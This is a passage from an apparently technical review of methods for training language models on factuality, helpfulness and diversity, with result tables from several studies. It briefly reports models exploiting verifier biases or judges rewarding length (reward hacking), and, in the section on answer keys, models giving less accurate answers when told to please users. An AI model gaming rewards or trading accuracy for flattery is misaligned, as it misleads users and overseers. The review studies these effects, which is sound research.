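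The helpfulness figures need some caution because Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of their ten utility benchmarks. This rule crudely limits losses in helpfulness but can't reverse them. The results use the same benchmarks, so Binary RAR's small losses partly reflect the stopping rule. The VeriScore run finished 22.8% down on AlpacaEval, which the rule should have prevented. Either the rule did not cover that run, or its checkpoints were too far apart to catch the fall.

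On Biography, the average number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model therefore dropped about 16 false claims per answer and almost no true ones. This is the strongest evidence that it became more selective and not just briefer. But Biography is a favourable case, because most of the model's original claims were false and it had few true ones to lose.

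Binary RAR also covers short questions, where "I don't know" earns the same reward of 1 as a correct answer. A model optimised only for this reward would always abstain, but the KL penalty again keeps the trained model close to the reference model's behaviour. Suppose the reference model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and abstains 2%. If training removes only the wrong answers, the trained model will be right 97% of the time. On a harder question, where the reference model is right 2% of the time and abstains 10%, the trained model will abstain 83% of the time.

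Qwen3-8B's results were similar. After training, it abstained on 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the prompt required a guess, it was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 20.2% before training, so training had not erased its knowledge of the answers.

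The method is sensitive to β. In one comparison, a β of 0.001 led to brief, uninformative answers and a lower AlpacaEval score, while 0.003 prevented this. A likely cause is the drift among equally rewarded answers that GX-Chen and colleagues observed, which a weak penalty does little to correct. The optimum can't explain the difference, since both values are tiny compared with a reward gap of 1. The main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 without collapsing, so the safe value seems to vary between models.

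### How many true claims survive?

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar reward without a KL penalty. A long answer earns 1 only if reference documents support every claim. To discourage thin answers, the reward subtracts 0.2 for a bare answer, 0.1 for one with some extra information and nothing for a rich one.

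That deduction is often too small to make a rich answer score higher than a bare one. At 95% accuracy per claim, a bare answer with five claims earns 0.77 − 0.2 = 0.57 on average, while a rich answer with 20 claims earns 0.36. The rich answer scores higher only if accuracy per claim is above about 98% or below about 73%, and in the second case only because the bare answer is too rarely error-free to offset the deduction.

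The table shows results for two models. LongFact prompts require detailed answers on many subjects. The last column is the number of claims multiplied by the share that were correct.

| Model and prompts | Claims per answer | Share correct | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 29% → 76% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 19.7 → 11.3 | 19% → 27% | 3.8 → 3.1 |
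| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 90% → 97% | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 23.3 → 15.9 | 85% → 91% | 19.7 → 14.5 |

On biographies, where the models were mostly wrong, they made many fewer false claims and about as many true ones as before. On LongFact, where they were already mostly right, each answer lost five or six true claims and about two false ones. Binary RAR kept the number of correct claims steady on Biography, but these results suggest it may not do so on subjects the model knows well.

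Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to restore detail. A reward for making as many claims as the original model lengthened the answers but gave the lowest accuracy. A reward for being more informative than the original model, as judged by a language model, did not produce more claims. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge penalized the original model's long answers for their errors and so favored the short ones.

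They also replaced the all-or-nothing score with the share of claims that the documents support, and this worked about as well. That is evidence against the view that a binary score is essential. Chen, Asai and colleagues hold that view, and in their tests graded rewards led the model to exploit the verifier's stylistic biases or to drift toward less relevant facts. The two studies differ in many other ways, including the KL penalty and the deduction for thin answers, so neither result settles the question.

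Binary RAR did less well in a later test. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran it on Qwen3-8B as a baseline for their own method in *Only Say What You Know*. Average precision over five benchmarks rose only from 60.2% to 62.7%, and precision on biographies fell from 30.7% to 29.6%. They used a different evaluator, which could change the size of the gain but is unlikely to turn a large gain on biographies into a small loss.

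### Adding detail and quality to the reward

The VeriScore reward in the Binary RAR comparison measured only factual precision. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which first appeared in August 2025, combined precision with two other terms:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

F is the number of claims that the evidence supports, and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the reference model's, and 0 otherwise. The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The second term rewards detail, and the third rewards general quality and relevance.

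An early experiment showed why the reward needed its third term. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but mostly irrelevant to the question.

After supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different reward weights. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

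| Terms in the reward | Precision | Correct claims | False or unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, quality (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

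Rewarding precision alone did not lead to short answers here. The number of correct claims rose, but some of the new facts had little to do with the question. The added 1 in the formula may have helped keep answers long, because an answer with a single true claim scores only 0.5, while an answer with ten true claims scores 0.91.

The detail term gave the best precision and the worst win rate, because the model added general facts that were true but less relevant. At λ = 0.01, doubling the number of correct claims adds only about 0.007 to the reward, yet the model's behaviour changed clearly under even this small incentive. The quality term fixed the problem but lowered precision by 1.6 points. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore left the detail term out of their main model.

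Training with DPO on pairs of more and less factual answers gave a precision of 67.8%, almost the same as the main model's, but a win rate of only 37.8%. The main model's win rate averaged 54.4%, ranging from 65.2% on LongFact to 47.1% on the hard questions of a benchmark called Factory. A small Llama model judged quality during training and GPT-4o judged it afterwards, so the main model had not simply learned one judge's preferences. But both judges are language models and may share some preferences, and no people checked the results.

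### Rewarding recall as well as precision

Counting correct claims rewards any true fact, relevant or not. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, reward the model for including particular facts instead. Their method, KLCF, prepares a checklist for each question in four steps:

1. The base model answers the question eight times.
2. Another model splits the answers into separate claims.
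3. A verifier checks each claim against Wikipedia.
4. The supported claims, without duplicates and trivia, become the checklist.

The recall reward is the share of all checklist facts that a new answer states correctly. The precision reward counts only the checklist facts the answer mentions, and is the share of those it gets right. The truthfulness reward comes from a small model that estimates how likely each claim in the answer is to be true. The total also includes a general preference reward with a weight of 0.1 and a penalty for excessive length. Training needs no web searches, so the reward is about five times faster to compute than the search-based alternatives.

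Li and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-14B with different weights on the three factual rewards. LongWiki is a set of questions that need long answers based on Wikipedia. Win rates compare the trained model with the base model.

| Weights: recall, precision, truthfulness | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | Win rate, LongFact | Win rate, Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.661 | 0.435 | – | – |
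| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.695 | 0.490 | 96.4% | 79.3% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.434 | 0.679 | 49.2% | 22.9% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% | 15.3% |

With truthfulness alone, precision was highest, but recall fell by almost half and the judge preferred the base model's answers most of the time. The small preference reward was not enough to prevent this. The mixture that Li and colleagues chose, with half the weight on truthfulness, improved both precision and recall. But moving from equal weights to this mixture cut the win rate on Factory by 14 points, so choosing the weights still meant trading factuality against the judge's preference.

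The high win rates are partly due to a weak baseline. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the tuned version, is a better starting point for the test. KLCF raised its LongWiki recall from 0.548 to 0.708 and its precision from 0.548 to 0.580, and the resulting model won 97.6% of comparisons on LongFact and 67.1% on Factory. In the one example that Li and colleagues discuss in detail, the new answer is much longer than the original, so the judge may have rewarded length as well as content.

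The checklist contains only facts that the base model could already state, so KLCF trains a model to state those facts and doesn't add new ones. The checklist also sets the same target for every answer to a prompt. This is desirable for a biography, but it would push repeated answers toward the same content. None of these factuality studies measured how much several answers to one prompt differ, so their evidence on helpfulness doesn't show how a combined reward would affect the variety of stories.

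### Calibration-aware generation

All these rewards score the finished answer, so the model has to learn on its own which claims to drop. Luo and colleagues instead train it to mark doubtful material while it reasons and then leave that material out of the answer, a method they call calibration-aware generation.

A model first reasons and answers as usual, and VeriScore then checks each step of the reasoning. Steps with enough supported claims are labeled "reliable" and the others "unreliable". GPT-5 rewrites the answer so that its facts come only from reliable steps. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to produce the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer. A second stage trains smaller models to match a larger model that has learned the same skill.

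The cut-off between the two labels serves as the exchange rate between factuality and helpfulness. It works like the confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues propose for whole questions, but applies to each part of a long answer.

The results below are averages for Qwen3-8B over five benchmarks. Recall here means the number of supported claims relative to the number expected for that kind of question.

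| Training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 79.4% |
| VeriScore-based reward | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| Binary RAR | 62.7% | 76.2% |
| Calibration-aware generation | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| The same, with the second stage | 69.7% | 76.8% |

The gain in precision is much larger than the loss in recall, although answers became about 63% shorter. The recall figure may understate the loss, because it stops rising once an answer has the expected number of supported claims. An answer with far more than that number could lose many true claims without lowering its recall.

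The ranking also depends on the model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the two reward-based methods raised recall from 67.7% to about 81% and left precision near 63%. Calibration-aware generation raised recall slightly less, to 79.0%, but also raised precision to 70.4%. On an open-ended chat benchmark, judges preferred this method's answers for fluency, coherence and accuracy in most comparisons, but no published study has tested it on fiction.

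### How often do the two aims conflict?

A weighted sum of rewards involves a trade-off only when the rewards rank answers differently. If the more truthful of two answers is also the more helpful one, any positive weights will favour it. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, measured how often the labels in preference data disagree and asked whether this predicts training results.

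The researchers paired helpfulness with several other objectives from two datasets: HelpSteer, where people rated the answers, and UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 did. The conflict rate is the share of answer pairs, excluding ties, on which the helpfulness rating favours one answer and the rating for the other objective favours the other. They then trained models with multi-objective DPO, which learns from the helpfulness pairs and adjusts for how a reward model scores the same answers on the second objective. They trained a separate model for each weighting of the two objectives.

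The table gives the number of weights at which both average scores ended above the starting model's. The last column gives the same count for the same trained models when a sampling rule suppresses repetition.

| Objective paired with helpfulness | Labels from | Conflict rate | Both scores rose | Both rose, less repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 2.7% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Coherence | People | 6.7% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
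| Brevity | People | 77.4% | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Instruction following | GPT-4 | 16.4% | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 18.1% | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 19.2% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The single success for brevity is a helpfulness gain of under 0.01, which Tsoi and Dönmez do not count.

Correctness almost never conflicted with helpfulness, but truthfulness, which is nearly the same quality, conflicted with it on about a fifth of the pairs. The conflict therefore depends heavily on who labels the answers and which prompts the dataset contains.

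Much of the conflict between factuality and helpfulness may be a conflict over length. Human raters gave the higher helpfulness score to the wordier answer in 77% of pairs, while rewards for precision, and especially all-or-nothing rewards, tend to favour shorter answers. This would also explain why the methods that protect helpfulness either reward quality and coverage directly or keep the model answering much as it did before.

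A conflict between truthfulness and helpfulness can't fully explain the results for truthfulness. Even when truthfulness had 90% of the weight, its score fell from 0.595 to 0.570 under the repetition rule, while helpfulness rose from 0.442 to 0.543. Training mostly for truthfulness should have improved it. The trained model's answers were also longer, at 270 words against the starting model's 114, which gave it more chances to make mistakes.

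### Can reward-model scores settle the question?

A reward model produced the scores in that study, and adding a sampling rule to suppress repetition was enough to change them a great deal. Without the rule, some of the models trained on UltraFeedback wrote more than 900 words per answer, and nearly all their answers repeated phrases. In the truthfulness experiment, adding the rule raised the helpfulness score by about 0.12 and the truthfulness score by about 0.10. With the rule in place, changing the weight between the two objectives moved the truthfulness score by only about 0.03.

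Tsoi and Dönmez can't tell whether the less repetitive answers were more truthful or the reward model just scored repetition lower, and they conclude that an independent evaluator would have to decide. Part of the reward model's training data also came from the two datasets they used, and they trained only older 7-billion-parameter models, once each. The results are therefore better evidence of the weaknesses of such scores than of how often truth and helpfulness conflict in current models.

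Judges of overall quality can also miss factual errors. In one example from the Binary RAR study, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. When Chen, Asai and colleagues used that judge as the only reward, Qwen3-8B's average rate of false claims rose from 61.9% to 65.4%, while its AlpacaEval score stayed about the same.

An answer key avoids this problem, but only for questions that have one. An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, multiple-choice questions under two system instructions. One put accuracy first, even if that meant disagreeing with the user, while the other put the user's satisfaction first and told the model to avoid confrontation. All six models were less accurate under the second instruction, averaged across prompts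 with and without various kinds of pressure from the user.

This was an effect of prompting, so it does not show that training on preferences makes models less accurate. The instruction also asked for agreeableness, which is only one part of helpfulness. But the models had the same knowledge under both instructions, and telling them to please the user was enough to make them use it less well. A reward that measured only user satisfaction could rise while accuracy fell.

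## Can smoothing be set separately for each task or prompt?

Developers can set smoothing separately for each prompt, and methods that do something similar have improved results on mathematics and code. But these methods adjust to how hard a problem is or which answers pass a check. They do not distinguish between requests for facts and fiction. The one training experiment that switched by type of task made stories more varied but failed to keep factual answers consistent.

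### What the setting depends on

The standard objective averages over prompts, so each prompt x can have its own regularisation strength β(x) and its own divergence D_x:

average over prompts of [average reward − β(x) × D_x(π ‖ π_ref)]

If the model has enough capacity, the best distribution for one prompt doesn't depend on the settings for the others. In the earlier case, 80% of raters prefer answer A to B, and the reference model gives them equal probability. With reverse KL, setting β to 0.1 for a prompt that asks for a date makes A about a million times as likely as B, while setting it to 1 for a prompt that asks for a story keeps the odds at 4 to 1.

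A larger β also brings back the reference model's bad drafts and the names it uses most often, so a separate entropy weight or a changed reward may work better for stories.

Developers need to know why the probability is spread out, whichever tool they use. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) separates epistemic uncertainty, where the model lacks knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, where many continuations are valid. Random sampling leads to fabrication in the first case and useful variety in the second, so no fixed temperature suits both. But the model's probabilities can be identical in both cases, as with the earlier split of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 between three years or three stories.

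The number of good answers also matters, as Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, found when they added an entropy bonus to GRPO. The bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability, whatever the prompt. They also counted the distinct correct solutions per problem:

| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Change in pass@8 from the bonus |
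|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

In Countdown, the model must combine all the given numbers to reach a target number. The bonus helped where there were many solutions and hurt where there were few. Four tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern is what one would expect if no single setting suits every prompt.

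*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes training on a distribution over reward functions instead of a single one, which avoids the need to label tasks. Under this approach, varied answers are the rational response to not knowing what the user wants. Every plausible reward favours the same answer when the user asks for a date, but one reader of a story may want comedy and another tragedy, so a varied set of stories is a better response to that uncertainty. The developer then has to supply a realistic distribution of rewards.

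### Eight classes of task

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort prompts by what a user would regard as a meaningful difference between two responses:

| Class | Example | Useful difference |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | None |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | A different correct answer |
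| Random choice | Roll a make-believe die | A different option |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | A different method |
| Open problem or design | Design a comfortable, low-energy room | A different solution or method |
| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | A different factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Different creative elements, such as plot or genre |
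| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | A different view |

The class therefore determines both how much variety to encourage and what kind. Two solutions to the divisor problem should differ in method but agree on the number 9. A reward based on general semantic distance could favour a wrong number just because it is different.

In a small study, 11 annotators who hadn't seen the taxonomy judged whether the responses in 105 pairs from GPT-4o differed meaningfully. Their judgments had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with those of language models that used the taxonomy, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for differences in vocabulary. The study left out the mathematics problems, which several annotators could not follow.

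Jain and colleagues then used the taxonomy for sampling, without any training. The model first classifies the prompt. It then receives an instruction suited to that class, such as to keep the same answer or to vary the genre and point of view, and writes five responses in one output. For comparison, a general instruction asks only for different responses. These are the results for Claude 4 Sonnet, where quality is a score from 1 to 5 that language-model judges assign using a checklist for each prompt:

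| Class | Different responses out of 5, ordinary sampling | General instruction | Class-specific instruction | Quality, ordinary → class-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 1.28 | 1.17 | 1.08 | 3.09 → 3.26 |
| Problem with one solution | 1.04 | 1.31 | 1.85 | 4.33 → 4.17 |
| Encyclopedia question | 1.13 | 2.00 | 2.61 | 4.45 → 3.79 |
| Creative writing | 1.47 | 3.05 | 4.20 | 4.73 → 4.60 |
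| Advice or opinion | 1.25 | 3.50 | 4.32 | 4.85 → 4.24 |

Creative writing becomes much more diverse with little loss of quality. Jain and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between diversity and quality becomes negligible once both measures fit the task, but they average over task classes. On encyclopedia questions, quality fell by 0.7 points for Claude and 1 point for GPT-4o, perhaps partly because five responses had to share one output of at most 1,024 tokens.

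Consistent answers also aren't necessarily correct. On questions with one answer, the class-specific instruction cut GPT-4o's number of different answers from 2.1 to 1.0, but its accuracy on 50 SimpleQA questions was 28% with the instruction and 36% with ordinary sampling. That difference could be chance, but a model told to write five responses with the same answer can comply by repeating its first guess.

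The method also depends on the model classifying the prompt correctly. The three commercial models matched the human labels on 82% to 86% of prompts, but Llama-3.1-8B matched them on only 56% and Mistral-7B on 46%. A mistake can be serious, since the method would prompt a model that misread a factual question as a request for opinions to give five different answers.

### A diversity reward switched by task class

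Jain and colleagues also ran an exploratory training experiment, which appears to be the only published one that changes a diversity reward according to the class of task. It builds on DARLING, which multiplies each response's reward by its average distance from the other responses in its GRPO group. They replaced DARLING's general distance measure with GPT-4o's judgement of whether two responses differ in the way that matters for the class. For prompts with one correct answer, they reversed the factor so that responses received more reward when they agreed with each other.

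They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real chat prompts, with quality scores from a reward model, and counted the different responses out of five:

| Training | One correct answer | Encyclopedia | Creative writing | Advice or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.45 | 2.00 | 2.51 | 1.78 |
| GRPO | 4.00 | 1.04 | 1.67 | 1.36 |
| GRPO with DARLING | 4.26 | 2.13 | 3.53 | 1.89 |
| GRPO with class-specific DARLING | 3.89 | 4.00 | 4.36 | 3.32 |

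The class-specific reward succeeded for creative writing and advice, although GPT-4o was the judge in both training and evaluation. It failed on questions with one correct answer, where the trained model gave almost four different answers in five attempts, far more than before training. On a second set of prompts, chosen to balance the classes better, the reversed reward did slightly worse than ordinary DARLING, with 3.68 different answers compared with DARLING's 3.53.

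Most of this inconsistency came from plain GRPO rather than the diversity reward. The reversed reward may have failed to correct it because it multiplies the reward model's score by agreement, and the untrained Llama's answers to these questions scored about −0.95 on average. With a score of −1, an agreement of 0.9 gives −0.9, while an agreement of 0.1 gives −0.1, which is a higher reward. If training used the raw scores, it therefore rewarded disagreement on any question with a negative score. Even with that fixed, the reward would favour agreement rather than truth, and the untrained model answered only about 3% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. A reward that checks whether the answer is correct would be a better choice for this class.

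### Regularisation that follows difficulty

KAPPO, a method by Matrenok and colleagues, sets β for each prompt without classifying the prompt. They start from the goal of maximising pass@k instead of pass@1. If the trained model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The derivative with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1), so a small increase in p raises pass@k by about k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase.

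In the ordinary objective, the same increase in p raises the average reward by exactly that increase, a factor of 1. At the optimum, training for pass@k is therefore equivalent to ordinary training with the reward multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1). Since only the ratio of reward to β affects the optimum, dividing β by the same factor has the same effect:

β for this prompt = β / (k(1 − p)^(k−1))

With k = 4, the strength varies enormously:

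| Trained model's success rate, p | Strength for this prompt |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34β |
| 0.37 | β |
| 0.5 | 2β |
| 0.9 | 250β |

Training doesn't reveal p until it has finished, but p can be calculated in advance from the reference model's success rate, p_ref. Ordinary training multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). Putting the new strength in place of β and taking logarithms gives

k(1 − p)^(k−1) = β × log[p(1 − p_ref) / (p_ref(1 − p))]

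which has exactly one solution for p between 0 and 1. Matrenok and colleagues sample a batch of answers to each prompt from the reference model, estimate p_ref and solve the equation. This happens once and adds at most 5% to training time.

Suppose the reference model solves a problem half the time, β is 0.1 and k is 4. With KAPPO, the probability that a single attempt succeeds is p ≈ 0.715, so the strength for this prompt is about 1.1, eleven times β. At least one of four attempts succeeds 99.3% of the time. Under the ordinary objective, the optimal model would succeed on 99.995% of single attempts.

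The remaining 28% of attempts are wrong. In theory, therefore, KAPPO's heavier regularisation of easy problems preserves errors without adding variety among correct solutions, because the relative odds of those solutions are the same at every β. The ordinary optimum would even have a higher pass@4.

KAPPO's advantage must arise because real training never reaches the optimum on every problem. The ordinary objective gives equal credit for raising success from 90% to 100% on an easy problem and from 0% to 10% on a hard one. Matrenok and colleagues argue that the first improvement is often easier for a language model, because the model only has to repeat what it already does. Weakening the incentive on easy problems leaves more of the training effort for hard ones.

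They tested this by training OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B on MATH problems and evaluating them on AIME 2026, a competition newer than both models. With ordinary training (k = 1), the gains over the starting model were largest with a few attempts and shrank with more. Training with k = 2 or 4 usually gained less at one attempt but did better than ordinary training at many attempts. This pattern appeared both in DPO, with β set for each prompt, and in a reinforcement learning method with adjusted rewards. On the hardest MATH problems, the reinforcement learning method matched a dedicated pass@k algorithm while needing only one new answer per prompt at each step instead of k.

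Code required a different version because the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. With graded rewards, the right strength varies between answers to the same prompt, so no single β per prompt is equivalent. Matrenok and colleagues instead transformed each reward according to how often the answer would beat one from the reference model. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming contest tasks, the starting model eventually caught up with the ordinarily trained model as attempts increased, while models trained with a larger k kept more of an advantage.

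KAPPO responds only to difficulty, so it would treat a famous date and an easy sum alike and push the model less on both than on an obscure date. That adjustment is wrong for someone who reads only one reply, because k = 1 suits every date, famous or obscure. A story has no success rate unless someone defines which stories count as successes. A developer could choose k for each kind of prompt, with 1 for dates and a larger value for brainstorming, but that would again require a task label, and Matrenok and colleagues did not test it.

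Other "adaptive" settings depend even less on the prompt. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026), for example, multiplies β by 1.5 when the KL divergence rises more than 20% above a target and divides it by 1.5 when the divergence falls more than 20% below the target. All prompts share the same β at any point in the run.

### Smoothing only among correct answers

KAPPO's optimum preserves errors because its regularisation applies to right and wrong answers alike. Gai and colleagues treat the two differently. Their basic version of differential smoothing leaves the reward for a wrong answer unchanged and gives a correct answer y the reward

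1 − γ × log π_ref(y)

The logarithm of a probability is negative, so the second term is a bonus that is larger for answers the reference model rarely gives. At the optimum, correct answers have weights proportional to π_ref(y)^(1 − γ/β) × e^(1/β). If γ is half of β, the reference model's 9:1 odds between two correct methods become 3:1.

An entropy bonus for all answers would smooth the correct methods equally well, but it would also raise unlikely errors. Take the earlier reference model with a common correct method at 45% and a rare one at 5%, and suppose it spreads the other 50% over fifty different errors at 1% each. With a deliberately large β of 0.5, to make the effect visible, the optimal models are:

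| Reward | Correct answers | Odds between the two methods |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88% | 9:1 |
| Bonus for every unlikely answer | 57% | 3:1 |
| Bonus for unlikely correct answers only | 93% | 3:1 |
| The same, plus a penalty for unlikely wrong answers | 99% | 3:1 |

The general bonus does so much damage because there are usually many ways to be wrong, each unlikely. The last row shows Gai and colleagues' final method, DS-GRPO, which also changes the rewards of wrong answers. It subtracts more from less likely wrong answers, which counteracts the spread of rare errors.

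Gai and colleagues prove that, for any general bonus, some setting of the differential reward matches or exceeds it in both accuracy and diversity among correct answers, without moving the model further from the reference. The proof assumes that the reward is right for every answer. The printed inequality for diversity is reversed under their own definition, presumably by mistake.

On five mathematics benchmarks, DS-GRPO raised pass@1 by 0.2% to 2.9% over GRPO, and pass@64 by 0.5% to 6.7%. On Countdown, it gained about 4% at every number of attempts and worked better than either half of the method alone. Compared with the untrained model, GRPO was 9.5 points ahead at one attempt but 3.8 points behind at 8,192. DS-GRPO stayed ahead throughout that comparison, though its lead shrank from 12.7 points to 1.6.

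This approach needs no task label if the checker is reliable. If only one year is correct, the model has no other year to move probability to, and if a thousand stories are acceptable, it can spread probability over all of them. But the bonus applies to whole texts, so "1912" and "It happened in 1912" count as different answers. Longer texts also almost always have lower probability, so the bonus can reward padding or odd wording as well as new ideas. For stories, the checker would also have to be a learned judge of quality, and the bonus would spread probability to stories the judge wrongly accepts.

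### Gates and modes in open-ended training

Several methods from 2026 apply a similar idea to open-ended writing. *Creative Priming* (2026) uses as a baseline a version of GRPO whose reward is quality multiplied by diversity. Nonsense scores low under this reward, but greater diversity can still make up for a modest loss of quality. The reward sets no minimum quality, so a response with quality 0.6 and diversity 0.9 would score 0.54, while one with quality 0.9 and diversity 0.5 would score 0.45.

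*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) instead gives a response credit for diversity only if its quality exceeds a threshold that adapts to the prompt. The credit is the response's distance from the most similar other response in its group, so a close copy of any of them earns little. This sets the quality standard separately for each prompt, but doesn't adjust for how much variety the prompt calls for.

*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the reward for good writing depend on factual accuracy. Its reward model marks the parts of a response that the source text does not support. A response with no marked parts earns 1 plus a writing reward. A response with any marked parts earns no writing reward and loses points in proportion to how much of its text is marked. For Qwen3-4B, this method cut the rate of hallucinated responses on a question-answering test from 3.29% to 1.02% and raised a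 creative-writing score from 16.95% to 27.54%.

HARPO improved on both of its aims in the same model, but the evidence has gaps. The reward model used in training also measured the hallucinations, and it detected only 72% of hallucinated responses in human-labelled data. The writing score rates stories one at a time, so it doesn't measure variety. Adding the two rewards together gave a higher creative-writing score and slightly fewer hallucinations in question answering, but more in summaries.

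Policy Split, a method that Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Split*, propose, gives one model two modes and lets the system prompt select between them. In the normal mode, training rewards only correct answers. In the "high entropy" mode, it also rewards varied output and differences from the normal mode, but caps that bonus so that it can't turn a penalty for a wrong answer into a reward. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems alone:

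| Model | Average accuracy, mathematics, science and general knowledge | Creativity of stories, GPT-5 as judge | Difference in wording between stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.9% | 57.7 | 60.3 |
| Policy Split, normal mode | 75.2% | 57.9 | 61.7 |
| Policy Split, high-entropy mode | 71.5% | 62.5 | 65.3 |

In high-entropy mode, the model was less accurate but wrote more creative and varied stories, even though the training included no stories. Before training, the same system prompt hardly changed the model's output. This is good evidence that one set of weights can support two degrees of smoothing. A user or a classifier still has to choose the mode, and the choice applies to the whole reply.

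### A story set in a real battle

Some replies need both settings at once. In a short story about a drummer boy at the Battle of Waterloo, the model can invent the boy's name, his fears and what happens to him. But it should still set the battle in 1815 and have Napoleon lose, unless the user asks for alternative history.

Suppose the reference model gives the right year in 90% of its stories. It names the boy Thomas half the time and otherwise chooses evenly among fifty other names. If the name and the year are independent, raising the probabilities of whole stories to a power affects each of them separately:

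| Exponent | Right year | Boy named Thomas |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (sharpening) | 99% | 98% |
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 1/2 (smoothing) | 75% | 12% |

A good storyteller would achieve both the 99% in the first row and the 12% in the last, but no single exponent can do that. If the prompt is labelled "creative", a quarter of the stories contain a wrong year, and if it is labelled "factual", the boy is called Thomas in nearly all of them.

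Differential smoothing could in principle achieve both. If a checker rejected every story with a wrong year, training could remove those stories and smooth the names among the rest. The setting would still apply to whole stories, but the checker would have to assess each claim separately and identify which ones the user expects to be true. HARPO's reward model would not be suitable as it stands, because it would probably mark an invented drummer boy as a hallucination if the source text about Waterloo didn't mention him. Binary RAR's rule of penalising only contradictions would accept the boy, but might also accept a false detail about a regiment that the retrieved pages don't cover.

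Rejecting a whole story for one error would also favour stories with little history, just as all-or-nothing rewards favour short factual answers. Rewarding each claim separately would deduct points only for the wrong detail.

Existing methods that set regularisation for each token base it on entropy, which is the wrong signal here. *HTPO* (2026) encourages exploration at high-entropy tokens, where the model is undecided, and exploitation at low-entropy ones. SENT, the method in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025), applies a stronger KL penalty to low-entropy tokens to keep them from collapsing. Both methods aim to improve reasoning.

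In the Waterloo story, HTPO's rule would work as long as the model gave the correct year a high probability and spread its probability for the name over many options. In a story about an obscure battle, the year would also be a high-entropy token, so the rule would encourage the model to explore different years. And if earlier training had already made the model call every drummer boy Thomas, the name would have low entropy, and the rule would treat it like a fact.

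## Is it better to train for the two aims in stages?

Training in stages is not clearly better than training on everything at once. Stages let developers give each aim its own data, reward and regularisation strength, but a later stage can undo what the model learned in an earlier one. Models trained on everything at once usually score about as well, and this approach costs less than training separate specialists and combining them. The controlled comparisons tested mathematics, code and chat quality, but not whether models express confidence honestly or write varied stories.

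### The usual order

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, continue with preference training and finish with reinforcement learning, mostly on verifiable rewards. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report on the open models discussed earlier, describes what each stage adds to the Think models:

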